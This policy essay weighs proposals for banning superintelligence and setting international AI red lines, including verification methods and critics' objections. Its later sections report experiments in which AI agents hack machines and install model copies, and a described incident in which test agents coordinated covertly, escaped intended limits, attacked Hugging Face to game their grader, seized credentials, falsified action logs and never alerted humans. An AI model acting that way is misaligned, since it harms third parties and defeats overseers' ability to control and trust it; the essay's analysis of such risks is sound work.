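The compute cap would also be very intrusive. American and Chinese officials could each inspect the code and data for a training run in the other's country and refuse to permit it. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers, but accepts that some may prove undesirable. Much of this scrutiny would fall on people doing harmless work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that computing power has far more ordinary uses than uranium or even DNA synthesis equipment. Critics also fear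 that enforcement would concentrate power in a few governments.

Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept such inspections, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Military data centres would be especially hard to inspect. The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there, although a government would be most likely to hide a secret project at these sites.

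Technology could make the checks less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates visits by inspectors as established but invasive, and describes a newer, non-invasive method in which a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Aguirre suggests chips that connect only to approved partners and stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that versions able to resist secret tampering by a government were probably two to five years away.

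Testing for red lines affects far fewer people, since it mostly involves the few companies that build frontier models. But China would have little reason to rely on American evaluators' report about an American company, especially if the company could redact it. To convince a rival, a government would have to let foreign experts test its companies' unreleased models, which might be harder to accept than letting them count chips. Embedded evaluators seem less burdensome than the checks a ban would need, mainly because they provide less certainty.

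## What are the main objections to a ban?

Many critics doubt that America's rivals would ever agree to a ban, and inspectors can only check countries that have agreed to one. Others worry more about a ban that bound every country, because of who would enforce it and what people would lose. These objections would remain even if lawyers could define superintelligence in a way that didn't also ban useful AI.

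### Rivals might not stop

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, condemned the Sanders–Casar bill on 3 September 2026, the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would keep developing advanced AI, so the bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage" and leave the dangers in place. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that research would also move to less regulated countries, and that North Korea, Iran or criminal groups might pursue superintelligence in secret.

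How soon China would benefit depends on how far ahead American companies are. Most estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so these estimates also roughly compare the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a broad index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), only one model scored higher on another index from the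 same testing firm when Kimi K3.1 Pro launched in October.

Government testers have found a wider gap. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. By CAISI's scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. CAISI's estimate of the gap was larger partly because it included tests that it had never published. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can choose which public results to report, and their models' training data may have included the questions.

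The gap also seems to be wider in hacking, which matters most to security agencies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with four months overall in May. An earlier study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's previous model well below the newest frontier models.

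If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on at the same speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in roughly three to eight months. They might take longer if they depend on American models to train their own, and laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased models. Still, the American bill's pause would last until a new federal department had hired its staff and written its rules, which would probably take more than eight months.

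Supporters reply that they want everyone to stop at the same time. Aguirre says superintelligence needs international rules because a developer can escape a local ban by moving. The American bill would direct the government to seek agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But its domestic prohibitions could take effect before any such agreement was reached, so Castro's objection is a serious one against the bill. It is much weaker against the MIRI draft treaty, under which the United States and China would stop together.

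China might have its own reasons to agree to a ban. In Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate, Tegmark distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with AI it controls, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to avoid the second because it would never let a company build something that might overthrow it. He cited as evidence Elon Musk's account of warning senior officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China. There were "a lot of long faces", and China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

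The story is secondhand, and rules for chatbots are very different from a ban on superintelligence. A government that values control might also conclude that it should build superintelligence first. But if Tegmark is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, building it first would bring no strategic advantage. Castro assumes that advanced AI would serve whichever country built it, which is plausible for the next few generations of models but much less certain for a superintelligence.

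The small gap is also a problem for opponents of a ban. Castro wants the United States to make its systems safer while staying ahead, but an American company that stopped to fix a serious fault would have only a few months before a Chinese model caught up, and perhaps less before a rival American model did.

Open-weight models also make delay risky, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in hacking in October. Epoch AI found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The 2025 statement would not cover GLM-5.3, because it is not a superintelligence. A law against dangerous precursors would have to restrict closed models first, because an ability that appears in one may be available to download within half a year.

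### A ban that the leading powers ignore

Even without a race, a ban might achieve nothing if only countries with no prospect of building superintelligence joined it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar problem. At the United Nations, 122 countries voted to adopt it in 2017, and it came into force in January 2021. It forbids its members to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and more than 70 countries have joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has, so the treaty has not directly eliminated any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons shameful over time, as earlier treaties did with landmines. Two differences between the cases favour a ban on superintelligence. The nuclear powers would have to give up weapons they already rely on, whereas nobody has a superintelligence yet. Countries without nuclear weapons also have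 little that the nuclear powers need, but the Netherlands and Taiwan make machines and chips that every leading AI developer depends on. A third difference counts against a ban, because an AI treaty, unlike a nuclear one, might not survive a single failure.

An American ban would matter even if no other country copied it, because it would stop the companies now in the lead. On the figures above, it would delay superintelligence by at least a few months. Whether the delay justified the ban's drawbacks would depend on how governments used the time. The British bill would achieve much less alone.

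### Who would hold the power?

Ball objects that even if every major country joined, a ban could be worse than having none. Finding out whether superintelligence is safe would require building at least large parts of one, and under a ban only an approved group could do so. Ball said in the debate that this group would hold "a monopoly, perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". Asked to choose, Ball feared tyranny more than losing the AI race to China. Ball imagines a small group controlling the technology, a protected middle class below it, and a large underclass with little say over their own lives.

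Ball made a shorter version of the argument when the 2025 statement came out, saying that any real policy based on the statement "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, answers in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the two critics offer only a choice between building superintelligence soon after it becomes possible and creating a global organisation with unchecked power. He sees no reason to accept that these are the only options, and argues that people would be more likely to find a third if they first said openly that they opposed building superintelligence that soon. The blogger Scott Alexander also asked Ball why even the worst version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing.

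This is a good defence of signing a statement of principle, but Mowshowitz does not describe the third option. Tegmark did so in the debate, proposing something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. An AI company would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that its system was acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm, including the overthrow of the government. The law would not need to define superintelligence. Tegmark compared this to the rules for nuclear reactors, under which a builder must show that the expected rate of meltdowns is below one in 10,000 years.

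Ball thought such an agency would soon have far too much power, because AI affects nearly every industry. Ball would not worry much about the result if the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But a panel that included trade unions and had to consider jobs, Ball thought, might block a useful model because it threatened someone's livelihood. Ball also argued that the FDA's trials, designed to measure average results in large groups, have held back treatments tailored to individual patients, and that an AI regulator would similarly lock in today's assumptions.

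Tegmark's main example of the need for prior approval was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but the worldwide total was about 10,000, and very few were American because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his case better, since it shows a regulator preventing a disaster that the manufacturer had not foreseen. It also weakens Ball's assurance that AI companies would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, because a company might not know that its model posed that risk.

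A national agency would not stop a laboratory abroad, so a complete ban would still need an international body. That body need not be very powerful. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in more than 180 countries without an army or any power to punish. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China block each other's inspections, which would seriously weaken enforcement but also limit the authority that Ball fears. His objection would be stronger if AI became so cheap to train that the body had to monitor home computers as well as data centres.

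Leaving superintelligence to the market could also concentrate power. Ball recognises part of this danger, and according to Wiblin he worries about "power imbalances" if AI companies come to be worth $50 trillion. Ball was at a think tank when the debate took place, but by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) and so had a professional interest in the question.

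### What people would lose

ITIF also argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for American families. Supporters of a ban reply that specialised AI would stay legal, and Tegmark wants to go "full steam ahead" with AI tools. Mowshowitz adds that the 2025 statement does not call for a halt to building ordinary AI. The statement's loudest critics mostly thought that superintelligence was years away. If they were right, a reasonable ban would barely affect the industry until then.

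That reply works for the statement but only partly for the American bill. Castro was responding to Sanders and Casar's summary, which describes a low threshold for superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI. Under the bill, a hospital could keep a program that reads X-rays but might not get the next general-purpose model, which could read the X-ray, search the medical literature and suggest an experiment.

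Ball described the kind of AI that a ban might prevent. It would solve the outstanding problems in mathematics, make a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years, outperform any person at programming and legal reasoning, and speed up AI research. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would threaten to take over the world. The statement might allow this system if it was still worse than people at enough other things, but the American bill would not, because the bill's list of precursors includes the ability to greatly accelerate AI research.

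Tegmark would presumably call Ball's system a tool if people could reliably control it, but they might not know whether they could until they had built it. The promise that people can keep AI's benefits under a ban therefore holds for narrow programs but becomes less certain as programs become more general, and the largest scientific gains may come from the general ones.

### Is the danger speculative?

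Castro accepts that advanced AI raises real questions but says that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative", while the benefits are already visible. Ball put the chance of AI taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He argued that people who imagine risks tend to overstate them because they picture society doing nothing in response. He said that someone who had seen today's AI tools five years earlier would have expected them to ruin elections and put all software engineers out of work.

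Ball made a similar point about self-improving AI. People have long used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers, and none of these loops has run out of control. Tegmark replied that humans were part of every loop and limited its speed. In a nuclear explosion, by contrast, each splitting atom sets off two more, and nobody can intervene between rounds. If AI systems could do all AI research, Tegmark thinks they might make more progress in a month than people would in a thousand years.

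Ball also argued, in an earlier essay, that superintelligence would not be able to "do anything". *What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to wipe people out, only better than they are. That is right, but it doesn't settle how much better the AI would have to be, or whether greater intelligence would be enough against eight billion people who control the power stations.

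Some sceptics used to dismiss the subject because few mainstream scientists took it seriously. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter answers them by citing the statement's signatories, who include five Nobel laureates. Their support shows that the concern is no longer fringe. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because Tegmark, who spoke to many of the first signatories, found that they had signed for very different reasons. Mullen, the retired admiral, saw a loss of control as a threat to national security, while some religious leaders objected to the idea of building a new god.

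Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if governments do not regulate. He bases this partly on a calculation he did with three students, in which a leading method for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time. The calculation is a mathematical model of systems that do not exist, so Castro could fairly call it speculative. Ball's estimate of 0.01% has no firmer basis, and he admits that nobody can prove the risk is zero.

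These estimates imply very different policies. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously to the critics, that a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived and, generously to the supporters, that waiting would remove the whole danger. The table shows how long a delay would have to last before the deaths it allowed equaled the deaths it was expected to prevent, counting only the eight billion people now alive.

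| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | Expected deaths | Delay that would cost as many lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ball's rough figure) | 800,000 | 5 days |
| 1% | 80 million | 16 months |
| 50% (Geoffrey Irving's estimate) | 4 billion | 67 years |
| 90% (Tegmark's figure, if losing control meant extinction) | 7.2 billion | 120 years |

Nobody could defend a long ban on these grounds at Ball's figure. At 1%, which is far below many researchers' estimates, a delay of a year would be worthwhile if it removed the danger. A ban can therefore be justified even with considerable doubt about the danger, but the case for it depends heavily on whether people would use the time to make superintelligence safer.

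Other critics think talk of superintelligence distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made this argument against the 2023 pause letter, pointing to exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport combines both objections in the title of an essay, *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*.

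A ban on superintelligence would not address most of these harms, but this is a weak objection because a parliament can restrict both face recognition and superintelligence in the same year. The two causes do compete for legislators' time and press coverage, but Newport's title suggests one way they might help each other. If the pursuit of superintelligence is causing harm today, a law that ended that pursuit would do some good even if superintelligence could never have been built.

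### Could the ban ever end?

The 2025 statement would lift its ban once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such a standard before people used it. Ball objected more to the conditions than to the ban. He said online that he would have kept quiet if the statement had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. He worried about the phrase on safety because he could not see how existing research could continue under it.

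Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent. Mowshowitz also thinks nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard would make the first condition easier to meet, but scientists would have to agree on what level of risk is acceptable.

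A temporary halt can end quickly or last for decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined the DNA of different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. They could test their precautions on weakened bacteria, and most of them wanted to get back to work. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling and promised to review the halt by 1990, but it is still in force. By the time whale numbers began to recover, many countries had come to oppose whaling on principle.

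Superintelligence could follow either path. Most AI researchers would presumably want to resume work, as the biologists did, but they may have no equivalent of a weakened bacterium. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's poll, winning American public support may be less of an obstacle than critics suppose, but winning the whole world's agreement would be much harder. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by another signatory, calls for a global consensus because superintelligence would put everyone at risk but benefit only some people. Any large country could then keep the ban in place by refusing its consent.

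Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and that its researchers think people cannot prevent it forever but can slow it down until the world is ready. A fixed date would answer the objection that the ban is in effect permanent, but it would not ensure that anyone has learned to control a superintelligence by then.

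## What are the main objections to red lines, and have some already been crossed?

Red lines cover things AI systems may already be doing, so critics can also ask whether the lines have been crossed, whereas objections to a ban mostly concern a machine that nobody has built. The Beijing lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from being "able" to do something, so a laboratory test can reveal a breach before anyone is harmed. The line on power seeking forbids actions, which means a system can breach it only through its conduct.

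### Copying

Researchers first reported that models had crossed the red line on self-replication nine months after the scientists drew it. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported that two language models, both less capable than the best models of the time, had copied themselves in more than half of the trials. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reached the same conclusion the following March, but noted that earlier evaluations had found no system able to do it.

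In this early work, the agents already had access to the computer that would hold the copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues made agents break in first. They gave each agent a single instruction to attack a second computer, find its login details and install a working AI model there. A run succeeded only if the new copy answered questions.

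| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 attempts. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, instead of copying themselves, because they cannot reach the company servers that hold their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from the same family, did copy itself in 16 of 48 runs. In a separate demonstration, it was given one prompt on a machine in Canada, then broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached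 one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

If "able" refers to what a system can do, Qwen3.6-27B crossed the line. The researchers told it to copy itself, but it needed no further approval or help after the prompt.

This is still far from an AI system spreading across the internet, because each target had a single common flaw and no other defences. If every copy of Qwen3.6-27B attacked one target this weak and then stopped, it would produce a third of a new copy on average, and the copying would soon stop. If every copy attacked four such targets, it would produce 1.3 new copies on average, and the number of copies would grow until the weak targets ran out.

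The experiment also measured ability, not inclination. Air and colleagues cite earlier work that gives some evidence on inclination. In that work, over half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

### The Hugging Face break-in and power seeking

The best evidence on power seeking comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give enough access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

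*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system for installing software, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also reached the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent.

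About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, but the agents kept finding new ones to try. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. OpenAI's security team received its first alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own test the next day.

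Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them, whereas Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the answers. The agents had worked out the hidden data within hours of starting to exchange messages, but they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that a grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had, without attacking another company.

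No human told the agents to carry out the attack, and in their reasoning they often described it as outside the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person and none that alerted one.

The agents also gained power "unduly", as the Beijing line puts it. They collected passwords and administrator rights that their task did not require, and of 100 sampled agents that joined the attack, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The line does not mention motives, so on any ordinary reading the agents breached it in the real world, even if they wanted a test score and not power for its own sake.

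The evidence for this account is good but not perfect. Hugging Face's records and OpenAI's own account support the main events. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published. Most of the about 1,300 transcripts they reviewed were far too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

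### Weapons

There is much less public evidence on whether AI substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

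Neither fact proves a breach. A model can answer questions better than an expert and still not help a beginner who makes mistakes handling the sample. The most direct experiment would have beginners try to make a real weapon, but that would be unethical, so researchers use harmless substitutes. In 2026 the IDAIS scientists wrote that the biological risks were "not far behind" those in hacking, as Tsinghua University reported. This is an expert warning about where the risks are heading, and it doesn't establish that models have already crossed the line.

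### Cyberattacks

The fourth red line concerns autonomous attacks that cause "serious" financial losses or similar harm. The attack on Hugging Face was certainly autonomous, but it is much less clear that the harm was serious.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the company's later finding that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. The company also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. If all of this cost $2 million, a start-up might call the loss serious, while a large bank would hardly notice it.

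But the line forbids being able to cause such losses, and the agents came close to showing that they could. One of them obtained a key that could delete machines Hugging Face was running. In its reasoning, the agent called using the key a huge ethical risk, and it left the machines alone while continuing other parts of the attack. Hugging Face therefore escaped worse damage partly because the agent decided not to use the key. On this reading, the agents crossed the line even if the losses were small.

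SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged readers to keep the incident in proportion because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so the test "measured a ceiling" rather than how a product behaves with its protections on. Wijk and colleagues agree that the usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is a weaker defence here than it would be for a product on sale, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Hugging Face was a real company. SANS also advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, which the later investigation largely did.

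### Deception

The agents put a lot of effort into deception, but most of it was not the kind the fifth line forbids. At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. These were small trials of a technique for fooling the automated marker, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. Some agents did describe malicious changes to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, but Hugging Face was neither their designer nor their regulator.

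An AI system would cross the line only if it "consistently" misled its designers or regulators about how dangerous it was. OpenAI's managers misunderstood their models that summer, but not because the models had fooled them. One of the company's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, and the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not realise what this meant.

One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". These agents left their plans on a message board, but more capable ones might be deceptive enough to hide theirs, which is one reason this warning could be the last.

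| Beijing line | Shown in a test? | Done in the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes, against weak targets | No confirmed case |
| Power seeking | A test is not enough, since the line forbids actions | Yes |
| Weapons | Not proved | No confirmed case |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, with safeguards reduced | Yes, but perhaps without "serious" loss |
| Deception | Only attempts to fool an automated marker | Not proved |

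### Are the lines too vague to breach?

The critics' first complaint is that two informed people could fill in that table differently. Futurism found one of the IDAIS statements "relatively vague" about the risks it was meant to prevent. Vague wording is also why researchers disagree about whether the red line on copying has been crossed. Some announced a breach in 2024, others were still looking for the ability in 2025, and each could defend their reading of the same sentence.

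The Beijing scientists expected this problem. Their IDAIS statement asked for tests that would make the lines precise before models had any serious chance of crossing them. For copying and hacking, models reached that point before the lines were precise.

No international body has the job of interpreting vaguely worded red lines, so a developer can choose the reading that suits it. Vague words are common in law, but they work there because judges interpret them, for example when deciding whether a driver took "reasonable" care.

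Better drafting would also help. A rule that no AI agent may enter a computer system without the system owner's permission would avoid the argument over which losses count as "serious". The July agents would have broken this rule before they reached Hugging Face, when they took over a program that another company's customer was running. The rule would also cover many trivial cases, but a regulator could set lower penalties for those.

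### Abilities that grow by degrees

Even with a precise red line, it may be unclear when to act. Claude's success rate in the copying experiment rose from 6% to 16% and then to 81% within nine months. Two successes in 36 attempts were already enough to prove that Claude Opus 4 could sometimes do it, but few people would have stopped a company's work over that result.

The warning signs at OpenAI that summer also came one at a time, and each probably looked like an ordinary fault. An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May. Agents reached the internet on 26 May, gained administrator rights over the software system on 26 June and caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed testing within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

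Supporters can answer that the law often sets a sharp limit on a gradual danger. Alcohol impairs drivers by degrees, but a legislature can still set a blood-alcohol limit that police can enforce. The limit has to be low enough to leave time to respond. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been the first Claude model to exceed a 50% limit for copying, and by a wide margin. A 10% limit would have given regulators a warning three months earlier, with Opus 4.5.

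A limit also fails as a red line if the developer can withdraw it as its models approach it. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that the company downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer delays a release. The companies may have had good reasons, since copying itself is only one part of what a dangerous system would need to do.

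### What happens after a breach?

A ban without consequences may do little more than embarrass whoever ignores it. After the break-in, OpenAI itself chose to lock away the research model, delay some of its largest training runs and tighten its safeguards.

Public authorities had to rely on laws written for other purposes. A group of American states demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing behind the attack, and Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every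 major AI laboratory had identified. If that is true, it supports a rule covering all of these companies more than it supports blaming one.

Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers. The courts convicted the student because he had meant to enter other people's computers, even though he had not meant to damage them. OpenAI's staff apparently did not intend to do either, and a law against intentional intrusion does not fit well when software breaks in because its owner was careless.

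Red lines could fill this gap if governments set the consequences in advance. One could be the loss of market access, as the IDAIS scientists proposed. Losing Europe or India would cost a company that sells worldwide far more than most fines. Governments could also require an outside inquiry after every serious incident, much as they do after a plane crash. In July, the investigators came because OpenAI invited them. METR has called for independent investigations into why models misbehave, and a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

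The bills in Washington and London show that drafters can attach penalties to either kind of limit.

### Do the limits hinder defenders?

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests because records of an attack look much like preparations for one. They instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

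A red line on hacking ability would make this worse if it applied to every model, because the attacker may ignore the rule or use a model downloaded earlier, while the victim obeys it. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures and advised other companies to have a suitable model ready before an attack. A regulator could also let developers give vetted defenders fuller access, but that would protect large companies better than small ones, which are less likely to have been vetted by the time they need help.

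A broader objection is that red lines would stop innovation. The moderator of a discussion at the United Nations in September 2025 raised it with Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, according to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM. That is true, but a particular red line could still block useful work. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would barely affect industry, whereas a strict rule against hacking ability would take a useful tool away from programmers.

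### One list for several causes

The seven subjects in The Future Society's workshop report range from loss of control to human rights and justice. Some people who fear extinction from AI think lists this long are risky. A government that watches its citizens with face recognition might accept a limit on self-copying AI but reject a treaty that also banned mass surveillance. Diplomats might also spend years negotiating limits on police cameras while more dangerous systems improved. Human rights groups worry instead that governments will agree to red lines on distant catastrophes but continue mass surveillance.

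Wang Dong of Peking University sees "marked divergence" among countries over AI's risks and the boundaries it needs, China Daily reported. The Global Call's organisers regard such disagreement as a reason to start with prohibitions. One speaker at the launch argued that even if nations cannot agree on what they want from AI, they "must at least agree on what AI must never do", The Verge Today reported.

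This is partly right, because people who want very different things can fear the same outcome, but they may not share all the fears behind the Call's ten examples. The easiest solution would be to cover the examples in separate treaties. Countries banned chemical weapons, landmines and torture in different treaties with different members, so they didn't have to agree on all three before banning one. The campaign would lose some of its unity, since a human rights group has less reason to lobby for a treaty that covers only self-copying AI, but the great powers would be more likely to sign something.

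### A race that continues

Supporters of a ban object more fundamentally that red lines forbid certain results but leave companies free to compete for ever more capable systems. A developer that reaches a red line can add a safeguard, pass the test and carry on towards superintelligence. In its report on the break-in, for example, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and also described the safeguards it was preparing for its next, more capable model, Astra.

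If safeguards fail more often as models improve, a company could obey every red line until it lost control, and by then there might be nobody able to enforce them. This argument is strong against a list that permits any ability as long as the safeguards hold, but weaker against the strict reading of the Beijing lines, which would rule out superintelligence.

Aguirre, whose institute organised the superintelligence statement, endorsed red lines at the United Nations, saying that "certain systems should not be built or deployed". A ban on superintelligence could be one of those red lines.

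The organisers' main answer is that agreeing on a few limits would build the institutions needed for more. The Venice statement by IDAIS describes its proposed international body as "a critical initial coordination mechanism". Inspectors who had spent five years checking for self-copying would know the laboratories and have some of their trust. Governments that wanted to ban superintelligence could then extend the existing agreement, which is easier than negotiating a new one during a crisis. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) describes the United States and China as unlikely to slow down even for red lines. If so, they are even less likely to accept a ban, and a small agreement may be the only one available.

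Aguirre cites nuclear weapons diplomacy as grounds for hope, but its history supports both sides. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by 1986. But negotiations continued, and in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Getting from the first narrow limit to that agreement took 24 years, whereas Sam Altman estimated in 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five.

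## Which proposals have AI developers endorsed?

None of the leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) has signed the superintelligence statement or the Global Call as a company, though some of their employees have signed one or the other as individuals. In 2026 several of their chief executives publicly supported a third option, slowing AI development without stopping it.

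### Signatures on the two calls

Some senior people in the industry signed the Global Call, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a Google DeepMind scientist known for inventing an early method of generating realistic images. Organisations could sign too, but these three people's employers did not.

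Some researchers at the leading developers signed the superintelligence statement, but none of those companies' chief executives signed it at launch. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had publicly acknowledged the danger in 2023 by signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. Elon Musk signed the pause letter that year and launched xAI a few months later.

Red lines are easier for an AI company's employees to support than a ban on superintelligence. A security chief can ask governments to stop AI from helping to make biological weapons without seeing any conflict with their job, but someone at OpenAI who signs the superintelligence statement is asking governments to forbid what Altman has described as the company's main purpose.

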